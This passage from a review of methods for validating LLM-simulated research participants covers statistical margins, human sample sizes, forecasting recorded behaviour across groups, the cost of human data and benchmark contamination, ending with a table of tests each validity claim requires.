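On intentions, Sonnet passed easily at a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed, because the message hardly changed people's intentions. Two other models passed with effects in the wrong direction. The message did change people's beliefs, but Sonnet's average response was only about a fifth of the human one. Sonnet still reproduced the pattern in which people who had underestimated support the most changed their beliefs the most. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the belief result after seeing the data, so other researchers should repeat it with new experiments.

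The human study can also be too small to validate a simulation. With equal groups, it needs about 136 people per condition before any separate simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20, and about 540 at a margin of 0.10.

### Predicting what people do, and for which people

People often don't do what they say they will. If 60% of households say they would switch to a new electricity tariff but only 30% do, a simulation that reproduces the 60% matches the survey but predicts twice as many households switching as actually switch. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that anyone who wants to forecast behaviour should test against records of behaviour.

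One proposal is to set different requirements for different uses of simulated participants. For piloting a study, simulated answers should resemble people's in their average, their spread and their reaction to wording. A simulation that replaces people in a comparison must also reproduce the relations between variables and some known experimental effects, and it needs human data for calibration. A simulation used to forecast behaviour must predict what people did at least as well as simple base rates do, within every group that the decision affects.

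One example is a tariff that rewards people for charging electric cars when renewable power is plentiful. A simulation of how people respond can be checked against meter data showing when each household charges. The simulation might predict the average shift in charging times correctly but overstate the shift for tenants who rely on public chargers and understate it for people with a charger at home. A company that saw only the average could introduce a tariff whose benefits go mainly to homeowners. Kutzner and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the groups before validation and report the worst group's result as well as the average.

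Checking simulated participants against human data requires large human samples. With 30 people in a group, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the comparison may not distinguish a close match from a large error.

Kutzner and colleagues propose the framework without new experiments, and they know of no validation against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games. Four of the seven authors are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three authors' time. The authors disclose this, and in their checklist they ask every validation study to do the same.

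### Does the human data cost too much?

Simulated answers can be useful even when researchers also collect human data. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) points out that because these answers are nearly free, researchers can use much larger samples, which raise the chance of detecting an effect.

That holds for unbiased answers, but when the model is biased, a larger sample makes it more likely that researchers will mistake the bias for a real effect. Suppose a message has no effect on people, but the model wrongly gives it an effect of two percentage points. With 200 simulated people per condition and response shares near 60%, the result is statistically significant about 7% of the time. With 10,000 per condition, it is significant about 82% of the time.

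Hullman and colleagues raise a better objection, that researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias may be just as happy to use that data alone. Whether simulated answers are worth adding depends on the price of participants and the correlation between simulated and human answers. Suppose each participant costs $5 and 10,000 simulated answers cost $100. With 200 participants and a correlation of 0.5, the simulation adds the equivalent of 65 people, worth $325. With a correlation of 0.2, it adds about 8 people, worth $40, which is less than the simulation costs. If the participants were patients who cost $200 each, 65 of them would be worth $13,000, although a model may predict patients less well. Researchers can estimate the correlation with a small pilot before paying for the full study.

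*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) instead measures a model's value as the amount of human data another algorithm would need to predict equally well. A model could be equivalent to data from thousands of people by this measure and still save few participants in an experiment, because it doesn't need a high correlation to beat an algorithm with little data.

Audits cost money too, especially across several models. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers should spend most on testing the choices likely to affect their claim, and report which ones they left untested. Checking whether a prediction of no effect would pass costs nothing, because it uses only published numbers.

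### Are the benchmarks circular?

A model may pass a benchmark only because the published results were in its training data. Sonnet identified the experiment on American climate attitudes in all 20 attempts, although it never correctly reproduced the 79% figure from the message. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 simulation studies, only one of which compared the model's predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

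That study provides the best reply to the objection. *AI Forecasting*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on an earlier version of the archive, reports that GPT-4's accuracy remained high on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so memory can't explain all of its success. This reply covers only GPT-4, because newer models may have trained on the same studies since they were published. Each new model needs to be tested on experiments completed after its training cutoff.

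HumanStudy-Bench uses well-known experiments, some decades old, so its scores may be too high for the same reason. The models still missed the direction of half the effects, which suggests that exposure to a finding often isn't enough for a model to reproduce it.

Researchers can also create circularity by trying many prompts and reporting the one that best fits the human data. They can prevent this by using one part of the human data to choose the prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. Because human results are also uncertain, agreement with a single small study is weak evidence even if the study was not in the model's training data. Benchmarks should therefore include large replications and effects that turned out to be absent.

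### Which test each claim needs

Every study should disclose the exact model version, date of use, full prompts, sampling settings and number of runs. Providers change their models, and a validation result applies only to the version tested. The table lists the additional requirements for each claim.

| Claim | Minimum test | Result that would refute it | What else to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
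| The model predicts new people in a familiar experiment | Hold out people and compare with the untuned model and a cognitive model that adapts to each person | A baseline predicts equally well | Source of the training data, how researchers split it, training seeds |
| The model predicts choices in a new kind of task | Hold out whole families of experiments | The best untuned model does as well | Overlap with training tasks, end date of the training data |
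| The model uses the information people act on | Mask the information, and also change it | Predictions stay the same when people's choices change | Every altered prompt, scores for each experiment |
| The model can simulate whole sessions | Run it on its own choices and measure effects chosen beforehand | It lacks the human effect or gets stuck more often than people do | Seed for each run, failed runs |
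| An induced trait resembles the human trait | Compare untrained behaviour with human data and with copies trained on other labels | People lack the pattern, or every copy shows it | Model that wrote the data, all training seeds |
| A simulated average holds for a population | Pair simulated answers with those of people from that population | The measured error exceeds a tolerance set beforehand | Size and source of the human sample, correlation, weight λ |
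| The simulation represents particular groups | Compare averages and spread within groups named beforehand | The worst group's error exceeds the tolerance | People per group, persona prompts, groups without data |
| The simulation responds to an intervention as people do | Compare effects where a prediction of no effect would fail | The effect has the wrong sign or misses by more than the margin | Margin, human standard error, signs that the model knew the result |
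| The simulation forecasts real behaviour | Predict recorded behaviour within each affected group | Base rates predict equally well | Source and dates of the records, who paid for the validation |
| A pattern among simulated agents reflects a social process | Vary wording, design and model, and compare the pattern with human data | Equivalent wording reverses the conclusion, or people show no such pattern | All variants and seeds, choices left untested |
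| The model has revealed why people choose as they do | Run a human experiment on which rival explanations disagree | People behave as a rival explanation predicts | Which hypotheses came from the model, analyses chosen after seeing data |
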